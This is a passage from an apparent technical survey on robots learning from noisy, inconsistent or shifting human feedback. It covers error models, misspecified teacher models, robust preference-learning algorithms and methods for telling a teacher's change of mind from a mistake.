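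The driving studies collect this kind of evidence. Each person watches a short drive, chooses between two ways to continue it, and then chooses again from the point where the chosen drive ended. The program therefore has a record of what the person saw just before each answer, and can learn the weights for each mode and what triggers a switch between modes.

The version tested in the thesis is simpler than the general model. It has only two modes, and its G treats all moves between modes as equally likely, so the person's next mode depends on the last trajectory and not on their current mode. A driver furious at being cut off would be no more likely than a calm one to be furious after the next few seconds of driving. In simulation, the program learned the weights for both modes, even when the simulated drivers answered noisily. It was slower to learn what triggers a switch between modes.

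The evidence from real people is much weaker. Ten people answered questions about simulated driving, and the program learned two sets of weights for each person. They rated drives based on these weights higher than drives based on altered or random ones, so the program had learned something about their driving preferences. But each person's two sets were nearly the same, with average rewards that differed by 6% to 12%, and people's ratings didn't depend significantly on which mode they were supposed to be in.

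The thesis calls the result inconclusive. It suggests that legal driving leaves little room for different preferences, and that the simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry. Both explanations are reasonable, but a program that must produce two sets of weights would also produce similar ones if each person had a single, unchanging preference.

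## What goes wrong when a learner assumes fixed, independent noise

If a teacher's errors are independent and affect fewer than half of the ratings of any one action, they slow a robot's learning but don't stop it. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) tested this in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* with a simulated teacher that rated every move. The teacher preferred one action in each situation, and each rating had the same independent chance of being wrong.

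The robot had to sort objects or find its way through a maze. Each positive rating raised its preference for an action by a fixed amount, and each negative rating lowered it by the same amount. In some runs the teacher also made gestures, such as pointing left, whose meaning the robot had to learn. The table shows how many moves the robot needed to learn the task in 99% of training sessions.

| Wrong ratings | Sorting | Maze | Sorting, with gestures | Maze, with gestures |
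|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 503 | 393 | 103 | 39 |
| 10% | 892 | 871 | 142 | 47 |
| 30% | 4,065 | 5,681 | 643 | 135 |
| 50% | Never learned | Never learned | Never learned | Learned in 3 of 1,000 sessions |

With an error rate of e, each rating moves a preference in the right direction by an average of 1 − 2e of a full step. That is 0.8 of a step at 10%, 0.4 at 30% and nothing at 50%. Gestures helped because the learner pooled evidence from every situation with the same gesture, so errors averaged out over more ratings. The gestures were always correct in this test.

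At a 50% error rate, the ratings were worse than no ratings. A maze learner that used only a written reward function eventually succeeded every time, but with random ratings added it never did. The ratings probably changed its preferences far more than the small rewards could.

### One misunderstanding, five votes

Policy shaping becomes overconfident when errors recur. Suppose the designer has set C, the assumed chance that a vote is correct, to 0.8, and the teacher approves of the same move five times. The formula gives:

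P(action is right) = 0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) = 0.999

If the move is wrong, the teacher has made five errors in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of that would be 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, low enough for the program to rule it out. But a teacher who doesn't know about the arm's joint limits will make all five errors for the same reason.

Suppose a teacher misunderstands 10% of situations and therefore means to give the wrong rating in them. In every situation, the teacher also presses the wrong button 12.5% of the time. Then 20% of the ratings are wrong (0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.875), so a C of 0.8 is exactly right on average. The table compares the formula's confidence with the correct probability for this teacher.

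| Approvals in a row | Policy shaping | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 20 | Practically 100% | 90.0% |

After five approvals, the move is about a hundred times as likely to be wrong as the formula predicts. Further approvals don't help, because they can only rule out accidental button presses. To be more than 90% sure that the move is right, the robot needs evidence that the teacher's misunderstanding doesn't affect, such as the trusted reward that REPaIR uses.

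An overall error rate can therefore be misleading. Najar and colleagues' robot always learned when a random 10% of ratings were wrong. A teacher who rates everything wrongly in 10% of situations and everything correctly in the rest has the same error rate. But a robot that learns each situation separately will keep making the wrong move in those situations, however long the teaching lasts.

### Votes for an abandoned goal

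Suppose the teacher has approved of a move 20 more times than they disapproved, and then changes the goal so that the move is wrong. With C at 0.8, each net approval multiplies the odds by four, so the program calculates odds of about a trillion to one that the move is right. After ten disapprovals the odds are still about a million to one, and it takes 20 to make them even.

That assumes the teacher makes no mistakes about the new goal. If 20% of the new votes are wrong, each new vote lowers the count by only 0.6 on average, so the teacher needs about 33. Lowering C makes the program less certain throughout but doesn't shorten the wait, because the probability still reaches one half only when approvals and disapprovals are equal. Teachers who taught the old goal better therefore need longer to undo it.

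The same applies to every other move the teacher has praised. If 50 moves on the way to the old goal each have 20 net approvals, the teacher must give 1,000 disapprovals to cancel them out. Few people would persist that long without seeing an effect. In the cake-baking study, people soon stopped attaching messages to particular objects when doing so seemed to make no difference.

TAMER discounts old ratings faster. With a step size of 0.1, if its prediction has reached +1 and the teacher starts giving −1, the prediction falls below zero after seven ratings, whether the teacher had given praise 100 or 10,000 times before. The drawback is that random errors keep the prediction from settling. If a teacher with fixed criteria gives the wrong rating 20% of the time, the prediction keeps fluctuating around its average of 0.6, typically by about 0.18.

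### The wrong rationality parameter

A learner that uses the Boltzmann model can misjudge how strongly a teacher prefers one action to another if it assumes the wrong value of b, the rationality parameter. A teacher who values a gentle press of the button 1 point more than a hard one, and whose true b is 1, will choose the gentle press 73% of the time. A learner that assumes b = 5 would expect a teacher with a 1-point gap to choose the gentle press almost every time, so it infers a gap of only 0.2 points.

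This does no harm if the learner only has to rank the presses, because every gap shrinks by the same factor. But if the designer subtracts 0.5 points for the extra time a gentle press takes, the arm will press hard, even though the teacher values gentleness at 1 point.

Assuming a single b can also change the ranking. Suppose the teacher cares equally about speed and gentleness, but notices differences in speed easily (b = 5) and in gentleness poorly (b = 1). A learner that assumes the same b for both will treat speed as five times as important as gentleness. If it assumes b = 5, it will value speed at 1 point and gentleness at 0.2. If it assumes b = 1, it will value them at 5 points and 1 point.

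More data makes the learner more confident in this mistaken estimate. With b set to 5, its estimate for gentleness would be 0.2, although the true value is always 1. The standard error would be about 0.05 after 100 comparisons and about 0.005 after 10,000.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the general pattern. Let R\* be the teacher's true reward, g the process that turns it into feedback, and f the process the learner assumes. The learner converges to a reward R_H for which:

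f(R_H) = g(R\*)

The learner finds a reward that would make the teacher it assumes behave like the real one. If the assumed and real feedback processes differ, R_H can differ from R\*, and more feedback from the same teacher doesn't remove the difference.

If the teacher also misunderstands how the robot's world works, R_H can mix what they want with what they wrongly believe. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives an example in which a learner with unlimited data assigns a high reward to moving left from the leftmost square, although the move leads nowhere and reduces the person's reward. Similarly, if a teacher doesn't know about the robot's joint limits, a learner could infer that the teacher values the paths those limits rule out for their own sake.

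The learner can also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper can't properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages, and a robot that doesn't realise this concludes that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the extreme case, the robot takes the person's feedback to be the worst possible for their true reward, and updates strongly towards the opposite of what they want. A robot could make a milder version of this mistake with someone who can only reach one side of its arm.

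### How much a small modelling error matters

No model of a teacher will be exactly right, so designers need to know how quickly the learned reward gets worse as the model becomes less accurate. Most research on this covers people who teach by performing the task themselves, but a learner faces the same problem with ratings.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew how a simulated person was irrational with learners that always assumed a Boltzmann model with b = 10. The wrong assumption hurt learning far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. The Boltzmann learner concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

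Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging one applies to any task with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to push. For any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person whose behavior differs arbitrarily little from the learner's model in every situation, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half its maximum, so on a scale from 0 to 1, the learner would be off by more than 0.7.

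The proof uses a hypothetical person who is strongly drawn to exactly the recorded actions. Each attraction covers such a narrow range that it hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but it completely changes what a learner can infer about the reward from those actions. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since there is no reason for a real person's quirks to match the recorded actions.

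The encouraging result rules out such people by assuming that the probability of each action changes smoothly with the reward (technically, that it is *strongly log-concave* in the reward's parameters). Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Then:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

Here c measures how strongly the assumption holds. D is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the person's choices and the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person encounters. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Halving D halves the limit on the error, so even an imperfect improvement to the model is worth making.

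The limit can still be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues also derived a bound on D for short-sighted people. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.95, the bound is 640, which guarantees practically nothing.

Their experiments are more reassuring. Ten people flew a simulated lunar lander, and many crashed before reaching the pad because they consistently misjudged the effect of gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the group's flights, then changed the learner's model of the pilot in stages from nearly perfect to this imitation. The closer the model got to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred the pilots' goal. But the learner had to infer only one number, the horizontal position of the landing pad, and a robot that learns dozens of reward weights can go wrong in many more ways.

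### Testing on teachers that never change

Researchers can easily miss these failures if they test a learner on a simulated teacher that behaves as the learner assumes. Huang and colleagues, who studied people rating the cup-placing arm, also reviewed 18 papers on robots that learn from feedback. Thirteen came from three leading robotics conferences between 2020 and 2022, and the other five introduced well-known algorithms, including TAMER, policy shaping and COACH. Three papers used only simulated teachers, five used only people, and ten used both.

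Most of the simulated teachers were perfect and answered immediately. Only one paper added an imperfect simulated teacher, with the 32.7% error rate that Wang and colleagues had measured in their grid world. Yet 11 of the 18 papers acknowledged that people give feedback differently from simulated teachers.

Huang and colleagues then tested what happens when a simulated teacher is imperfect. A program that combined TAMER with ordinary reinforcement learning had to pick up and drop off passengers in a simple taxi game. The researchers changed one feature of the teacher at a time and trained the program five times at each setting, with 2,000 episodes per run.

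| What changed | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| Feedback became rarer | Slower |
| Feedback came later | Slower |
| Feedback became less accurate | Slower |
| The teacher accepted worse actions | Much worse, until the program couldn't learn the task |
| The teacher favoured praise or criticism | Little effect, unless the teacher gave only praise |

The weak effect of bias surprised the researchers, who attributed it to the simple game and the long training. Bias mattered more in the first 250 episodes, but most people would teach for far fewer episodes than that. In the same paper's study with the real arm, participants rated only ten attempts.

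The way the researchers simulated bias probably also made it less harmful. A simulated teacher biased towards praise skipped some criticism but never praised a bad move, so the program lost some information but received none that was false. The result doesn't show that a robot can cope with a teacher who praises its mistakes out of kindness. In the study with the real arm, 90% of the participants had a slight positive bias.

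Each simulated teacher also kept the same settings for all 2,000 episodes, so the test couldn't show what happens when a teacher's standard rises or their goal changes.

### Six teachers in a benchmark

An earlier attempt to make simulated teachers more realistic is still in use. In 2021, most research on learning from comparisons relied on perfect simulated teachers. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, offered six teachers, each of which compares two short clips of a robot using a known reward function:

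- The *oracle* always picks the clip with the higher total reward.
- The *stochastic* teacher follows the Boltzmann model with b = 1.
- The *mistake* teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- The *skip* teacher refuses to answer when neither clip is good enough.
- The *equal* teacher calls two clips equally good when their rewards are close.
- The *myopic* teacher gives more weight to the end of each clip, so a moment ten steps before the end counts for only 35% as much as the last one.

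Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms on two simulated walking robots and two tasks for a robot arm. Both algorithms often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. On the harder walking task, the skip and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle, which suggests that designers should let people decline to choose.

Of the six teachers, only the myopic one makes the same mistake when shown the same two clips again. None of the six changes its standard or goal. Lee and colleagues tested each flaw separately, although the benchmark lets researchers combine them.

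### Learners built for noisy labels

Several newer algorithms try to detect wrong comparisons or reduce their influence. *RIME* (2024) introduced the filter that later researchers most often compare theirs with. The filter accepts answers close to what its current reward model predicts and reverses some that are far off. Once a recurring error has shaped that model, the correct answers will be the ones that seem far off.

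The share of wrong answers is a poor guide to the damage they do unless you also know where they fall. Li and colleagues tested RIME on several kinds of simulated errors, including errors concentrated where its reward model was least certain. When 40% of the answers for a simulated running robot were wrong at random, the robot's average score was 309. When the same share of errors fell on pairs of clips that the reward model scored almost equally, the average was 2. For a simulated walker, RIME scored higher with errors on similar-looking clips (360) than with random ones (120).

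Li and colleagues found the same thing when a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text, acted as the teacher for a learner that had to balance a pole on a cart. The model's answers were wrong 45.8% of the time, but mostly for pairs of images that looked alike, and the learner scored −201, where closer to zero is better. With the same share of random errors, it scored −2,237. A larger model was wrong only 7% of the time, but its learner did worse than one with equally many random errors (−158 against −22). That comparison comes from a single run, and they left studies with people for future work.

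*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models side by side. Each model selects the 60% of comparisons that best fit its predictions, and one of the other models trains on them, so no model relies entirely on its own predictions. The robot also gets one to three correct demonstrations of the task.

The researchers tested TREND mainly by reversing 20%, 30% or 40% of a simulated teacher's answers at random. On a button-pressing task with 40% reversed, an algorithm with no filter failed completely. Filtering with three models raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%, so the demonstration accounts for more than half of the improvement.

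TREND was also tested on a vision-language model's errors, which weren't random flips. When the model compared attempts to open a drawer, 36.4% of its answers were wrong, and TREND still succeeded about 90% of the time. On two other tasks, up to half of the model's answers were wrong, and TREND performed poorly. None of these tests used people's answers.

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, used comparisons made by people. Their method, SARA, puts all the preferred clips in one group and all the rejected clips in another, ignoring which clips were compared with each other. It learns what distinguishes the groups and rewards a robot for behaving like the preferred group, so one mislabelled clip has little influence.

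To test SARA, the researchers reversed 10%, 20% or 40% of the human answers at random. Its results stayed stable up to 20%, while some competing methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets. At 40%, every method got worse. But even the "0%" condition includes any mistakes people had already made, so the test measures how well SARA copes with added random errors, not how much the original human errors reduced its performance. If people often preferred the same bad behaviour, it would become part of what the preferred group has in common, and SARA would reward it.

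Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, train a robot on recorded behaviour without rewards, then use comparisons to select and refine what it should do. This avoids fitting a separate reward model, which can generalise poorly when comparisons are few. In their tests, the method matched or outperformed earlier methods with far fewer comparisons, and it remained robust when the comparisons were noisy.

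To test a learner on people's own errors, researchers also need a way to decide which answers are wrong. They could compare the answers with the task's official reward function, but people may judge a robot by something else, such as how smoothly it moves. If people contradicted the reward in well over half of the comparisons, carelessness alone couldn't explain it, because random choices would contradict the reward only about half the time. A filter that treated the reward as the truth would then discard or reverse most of their answers, even if those answers correctly described what they wanted.

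## Telling a change of mind from a mistake

A robot arm has learned to press the left-hand button, and its teacher has praised it every time. Now the teacher enters "bad". The arm should keep pressing the left-hand button if the teacher hit the wrong key, but stop if the teacher now wants the right-hand one.

The tests for *AdaHome* (2026), a smart-home assistant, include both cases. The user's preference goes A, A, B, A in one sequence and A, A, B, B in another. The first three steps are identical, so a program that sees only those steps can't predict the fourth correctly in both sequences. It needs either more evidence or an assumption about how often people change their minds.

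### How many contradictions it takes

Suppose the teacher has just contradicted the old goal k times in a row. Let e be the teacher's error rate, and let h be the probability, before those ratings, that the goal had just reversed. If the goal has reversed, each contradiction is a correct rating, with probability 1 − e. If it hasn't, each one is an error, with probability e. Every contradiction therefore multiplies the odds of a change by (1 − e)/e:

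odds of a change = h/(1 − h) × ((1 − e)/e)^k

With h at 0.01, the arm needs this many contradictions in a row:

| Error rate | For a change to be more likely than not | To be 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 4 |
| 20% | 4 | 5 |
| 32.7%, as in the grid-world study | 7 | 10 |
| 45% | 23 | 34 |

A rating that fits the old goal divides the odds by the same factor, so "bad, bad, good, bad" counts as only two contradictions. The right column to use depends on how much harm each mistake does. If switching wrongly does nine times as much harm as failing to switch, the arm should wait until it is 90% sure that the goal has changed.

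Policy shaping multiplies the odds in the same way, but it never starts a new count. In the previous section, a teacher whose votes were 80% reliable needed 20 disapprovals to cancel 20 net approvals. With a learner that allows a 1% chance of a reversal, the same teacher would need four disapprovals.

The weak point is h, the chance of a reversal at each rating, which nobody seems to have measured. If h is constant, a value of 0.01 means about one reversal per 100 ratings. Suppose h is instead 0.001 and the error rate is 10%. Then 1,000 ratings would contain about one real reversal and about one run of three mistakes by chance. An arm that switched after three contradictions in a row would be wrong about half the time, so it should wait for a fourth.

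The formula also assumes that the new goal is the exact opposite of the old one. If the teacher now wants a gentler press of the same button, most ratings of the arm's approach will be the same under both goals. Those ratings can't show whether the goal has changed, so the arm can count only the ratings that would differ between the two goals.

### When the errors aren't independent

Suppose the arm starts approaching the button from a new side, close to its joint limits, and the teacher objects to every safe detour. Before the objections, the chance that the teacher has changed the goal is 1%, and the chance that they misunderstand this part of the arm's range is 5%. The teacher would be about equally likely to object in either case. As in the previous section, more feedback of the same kind rules out only accidental key presses. The odds of a change against a misunderstanding stay at one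 to five, so the probability of a change can never rise above about 17%. The simple formula, with an error rate of 10%, would put it at 99.8% after five objections.

*PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, treats isolated contradictions as noise and repeated ones as a possible change in what the user wants. This is sensible for slips, but people also repeat their misunderstandings, so a repeated contradiction may still be a mistake.

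In the worst case, as with the two parcel boxes earlier, it is impossible to tell from the ratings whether the teacher has changed their mind or is making a mistake. A teacher holding the remote control upside down gives the same ratings as one who now wants the exact opposite.

### How fast to forget

A robot can also discard old ratings without deciding whether the goal has changed. It then has to choose how many recent ratings to keep.

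Suppose that the ratings of one move have variance s², and that their mean drifts by d with each rating. If the robot averages the last W ratings, it makes two kinds of error. Random mistakes give the average a variance of s²/W, which shrinks as the window grows. But the ratings in the window are about W/2 ratings old on average, so the result lags behind the teacher by about dW/2. The expected squared error is the sum:

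s²/W + d²W²/4

Its slope with respect to W is −s²/W² + d²W/2. Setting this to zero gives the best window:

W³ = 2s²/d²

If a teacher gives +1 or −1 and flips 20% of the ratings, the mean rating for a good move is 0.6 and the variance is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the mean drifts by 0.02 per rating, W³ is 3,200 and the best window is about 15 ratings. The typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is then 0.26. It would be 0.36 with a window of 5, mostly from random mistakes, and 0.51 with a window of 50, mostly from outdated ratings.

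A teacher who drifts more slowly, by 0.001 per rating, calls for a window of about 109 ratings. But if that teacher suddenly reverses the goal, the average will have the wrong sign for about 55 ratings. With a window of 5, the sign would be corrected after three ratings, but it would also be wrong about 6% of the time when the teacher hasn't changed.

No single window length suits both kinds of change. Right after a reversal, the robot should use only the ratings given since then, and the window should grow again with each new rating. A fixed step size has the same problem. The step size of 0.1 in the earlier TAMER examples smooths out random mistakes about as well as a window of 19 ratings, however steady the teacher is.

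### What learning theory can promise

Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, studied a learner that predicts a label for each new example and then sees the right answer. The rule that produces the labels can change at every step, but the new rule may disagree with the previous one on at most a share Δ of examples. Methods from earlier research keep the learner's error rate to the order of:

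√(V Δ log(1/Δ))

V is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that the possible rules can label in every combination, which measures how flexible the rules are. The square root comes from a trade-off like the one for the averaging window. In a window of m examples, the share of outdated labels grows in proportion to mΔ, while the error from having too few examples falls roughly as V/m. The two balance when m is about √(V/Δ). If V is 10 and Δ is 0.001, the window would be about 100 examples and the error rate about 10%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Lower bounds for several common classes of rules show that no algorithm can do much better.

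Those methods must be given the drift rate, a requirement that Hanneke and colleagues removed. Their learner finds the longest recent stretch of examples that a single rule can fit with few mistakes. When there is little drift, the stretch keeps growing. After a sudden change, no single rule fits both the old and new labels, so the stretch reaches back only about as far as the change.

They also showed that the learner's share of mistakes falls towards zero if the total amount of drift grows more slowly than the number of examples. For some simple classes of rules, this condition is also necessary. A robot could in principle catch up with a teacher who changes their mind less and less often, but it will keep making mistakes if the teacher goes on changing at the same rate.

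People who teach robots break several of the assumptions behind these results:

- Each label must be correct for the current rule. If a third of the labels are mistakes, even the right rule will seem to fail on a long stretch, and the learner will eventually cut its window short although nothing has changed.
- The examples must be independent draws from a fixed source. A robot's next move depends on where the last one left it and on what it has learned.
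- The changes in the rule can't depend on the examples. Someone who discovers a preference for slow handovers by watching one, or who raises their standard because the robot has improved, is changing in response to the examples.

When feedback comes as comparisons, whether a learner can track shifts in people's preferences depends on how orderly those preferences are. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (2023) considers a learner that repeatedly picks two options and sees which one wins. If the only guarantee is that, at any moment, one option tends to beat each of the others, no algorithm can make its average loss approach zero in every case, even when no shift in preference is significant.

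If preferences also meet two conditions at each moment, an algorithm can limit its total loss without being given the number of significant shifts in advance. When A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A must beat C at least as reliably as A beats B and as B beats C, and A's margin over C can't exceed the sum of the other two margins. The Boltzmann model meets both conditions. With K options, L significant shifts and T comparisons, the total loss then grows roughly as √(KLT). But a teacher who judges speed in one comparison and gentleness in the next may not meet these conditions, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

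### Detecting a switch from what people do

Recent robots that detect changes of mind mostly watch people's movements and actions, which carry more information than ratings. If good and bad ratings are equally likely, a rating supplies about 0.53 bits when 10% of ratings are wrong and about 0.09 bits when 32.7% are wrong.

In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025), ten people assembled electrical connectors with a robot arm. Each person lined up the parts in any order, and the arm pushed them together. If a push failed, the person could take hold of the arm and guide it. The robot tracked the person's wrist 30 times a second to work out which part they were reaching for and whether they wanted to guide the arm.

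At each step, the program set the probability that the person's intention had stayed the same at 99%. This corresponds to the h of 0.01 in the odds calculation, but at 30 steps a second it implies a change about every three seconds. The program therefore recorded that someone was working on a part only if the probability of this stayed above 80% for two seconds, which filtered out hands that were just passing by.

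When the robot inferred that someone wanted to guide it, it began to move towards their hand but kept checking that inference. If the hand seemed for more than a second to be heading for a part, the robot backed away. In trials with at least one false alarm, people used an average of 9.25 joules to move the arm with this check and 20.49 without it, although both figures have wide margins of error. They rated the robot's understanding of how they wanted to interact at 4.7 out of 5 with the check and 3.7 without it (p < 0.05). A robot that learns from ratings could do something similar by trying out a new goal but keeping the old one until the teacher confirms the change.

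Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, compared methods for detecting when one of two simulated robot arms sharing a workspace switched its behaviour, for example from helping to blocking. A standard method, Bayesian changepoint detection, estimates how long ago the last change happened. With an assumed 1% chance of a change at each step, it caught 58.1% of the switches within three steps, or 150 milliseconds. The researchers' own method caught 85.7%, and the slowest caught 30.4%.

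They report that every method caught every switch within five steps, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that at least a quarter of one detector's delays were six steps or more. In any case, noticing the switch a tenth of a second sooner made little difference to safety compared with having a detector at all. After the switch, the arms collided 2.34 times per episode without a detector and between 0.99 and 1.29 times with one.

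The cooking robot built by Ghose and colleagues can sometimes detect from a single action that a person has changed their mind. If someone making a salad reaches for chocolate, the action fits no salad recipe and is an unlikely mistake. Feedback that consists only of "bad" lacks the detail that makes this inference possible.

Words can be even more informative. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) designed an assistant that keeps written notes on each user's preferences and rewrites them after a correction such as "Actually, I like Sprite most now". They proved that when an instruction is otherwise clear, the assistant makes at most one mistake per change of preference. A program that never uses corrections keeps making mistakes at a constant rate.

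The proof assumes that each correction gives the right action, so the assistant can learn from one piece of feedback both that the preference has changed and what it has changed to. If the teacher makes mistakes, an assistant that rewrites its notes immediately will replace a good note with a bad one after every wrong correction. Even a correct correction can mislead the assistant. If a user who likes Coke asks for tea because they are sleepy, the assistant should keep the original note and add an exception.

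Programs can miss a change altogether when the evidence comes only from conversation. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) tested an AI tutor in 1,000 dialogues in which the student's preferred teaching style switched partway through. The tutor changed its style at the first opportunity in 39.8% of the dialogues and never made the right change in 33.8%.

In the physical tests, these robots tracked people's hands or actions, so the tests don't show how well a robot can detect a change of mind from ratings.

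### Repeating an old behaviour

A robot that isn't sure what a "bad" rating means can ask the teacher to rate an earlier behaviour again. Yu and colleagues repeated clips to measure how consistent people were, but a robot could also repeat behaviours to test possible explanations for the rating. It should choose behaviours for which those explanations predict different ratings.

Suppose the teacher used to approve when the arm drifted vaguely towards the left-hand button and has just said "bad" to the same drift. The robot could show three recordings, and apart from further slips, the ratings should be as follows:

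| What happened | Drifting to the left-hand button | Pressing it cleanly | Crashing into the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher slipped | Good | Good | Bad |
| The teacher's standard rose | Bad | Good | Bad |
| The teacher now wants the right-hand button | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| The remote is upside down | Bad | Bad | Good |

No two rows are the same, so these three questions can distinguish between explanations that all fit the original "bad". The crash is useful because it is bad under any goal the teacher might have. Identifying a misunderstanding confined to one part of the arm's range requires another comparison, between similar moves inside and outside that part.

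Each answer can still be wrong, so a teacher who often makes mistakes would have to rate several recordings of each kind. That takes time away from teaching. The robot should ask such questions only when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

### Saying what the robot has learned

A robot can show the teacher what it has concluded instead of asking for more ratings. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) studied this in a setting where the teacher creates the comparisons. For example, the teacher shows one table with the cup behind the plate and another with the cup in front, and marks the better one.

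A teacher who knows the goal can choose very informative examples. A robot that picks its own question gains at most one bit from the answer on average, enough to halve the possibilities. A well-chosen example from the teacher might rule out three quarters of them, which is two bits. But the teacher must know what the robot has already learned to choose such an example. If someone else has taught the robot in the meantime, the teacher may waste a turn on something the robot already knows.

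The robot therefore makes an *understanding statement*, in which it shows two arrangements and marks the one it believes is better. Mirenzi and Admoni compared two ways of choosing the statement. The simpler one summarises what the robot currently believes. The other, called ToM-2 for second-order theory of mind, estimates the teacher's outdated view of the robot and picks the statement that would correct it most.

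In simulations with four teachers taking turns, the robot needed about 1.1 rounds of teaching per feature of the task when it made no statements and 0.95 when it made ToM-2 statements. It needed 0.8 when the teachers always knew exactly what it had learned, and 1.6 when it chose its own questions.

The researchers then had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person alternated with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. With ToM-2 statements, the robot's final estimate of the goal was more accurate than with no statements (p = 0.006) or with simple summaries (p = 0.018), though the differences were small (0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations). The robot also learned more from the participants' own turns with ToM-2 statements than with no statements (p = 0.038), but not significantly more than with simple summaries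 (p = 0.476).

The goal in this study never changed, and participants could see a picture of it throughout. Only the teacher's idea of the robot went out of date. The results therefore show that people can use such statements to teach slightly better, but not that the statements help a robot recognise a change of mind.

After a surprising "bad", the robot arm could show a left-hand press and a right-hand press and mark the second as the one it now rates higher. A teacher who had hit the wrong key would probably object. But some people accept whatever a robot proposes, as eight of the 20 participants did in the sorting study by Koert and colleagues, so agreement is weaker evidence than an objection.

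### Revising only the affected labels

After a robot detects that the goal has changed, it still needs a way to handle the old ratings. Deleting them all wastes the ones that still apply, and asking the teacher to go through them again may take hours. The structured labelling tools described earlier let people revise a whole group of labels at once, but people still have to find the right groups.

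*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) automated that search on data such as payments and network traffic. The labels came from explicit rules rather than human teachers, and the study didn't involve robots. One example is a rule that marks any payment over 5,000 as suspicious. If the limit drops to 3,000, only the labels of payments between those amounts can change.

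For more complicated rules, the program records which conditions decided each label. Suppose a handover counted as good if it reached the person and was fast, and the teacher now wants it to reach the person and be quiet. A handover that never reached the person is bad under both rules, so it doesn't need rechecking. The program rechecks only the cases that the changed condition could affect. It then updates its predictions using the new labels and a sample of the old ones that still hold.

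| Method | Old records reprocessed | Changed labels found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old predictions | 0% | 0% | 82.7% |
| Learn from the latest fifth of the records | 20.0% | 63.2% | 88.5% |
| Wait for a drift detector (ADWIN), then retrain | 28.4% | 66.0% | 87.6% |
| Relabel selectively | 14.7% | 94.6% | 92.3% |
| Relabel everything | 100% | 100% | 92.8% |

Selective relabelling was almost as accurate as starting again and took 179 seconds instead of 993. According to the paper's proof, the method should find every changed label as long as it never marks an affected record as unaffected. It missed 5.4% of the changed labels, so the implementation evidently made some errors of this kind.

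Its advantage over the drift detector comes from being given the exact change in the rule. A teacher who says "bad" hasn't stated a new rule, and the robot usually has no record of why the teacher approved of something before. It would have to ask, or infer the reason from features such as speed and noise. If it inferred the wrong reason, it would relabel the wrong ratings.

The program also stores earlier versions of each rule. When a definition came back after two others had replaced it, the program was 90.6% accurate, compared with 91.5% the first time. A method that replayed a sample of old data was 88.7% accurate. A household robot could also store earlier versions of the rules it learned from the teacher who settled for plates.
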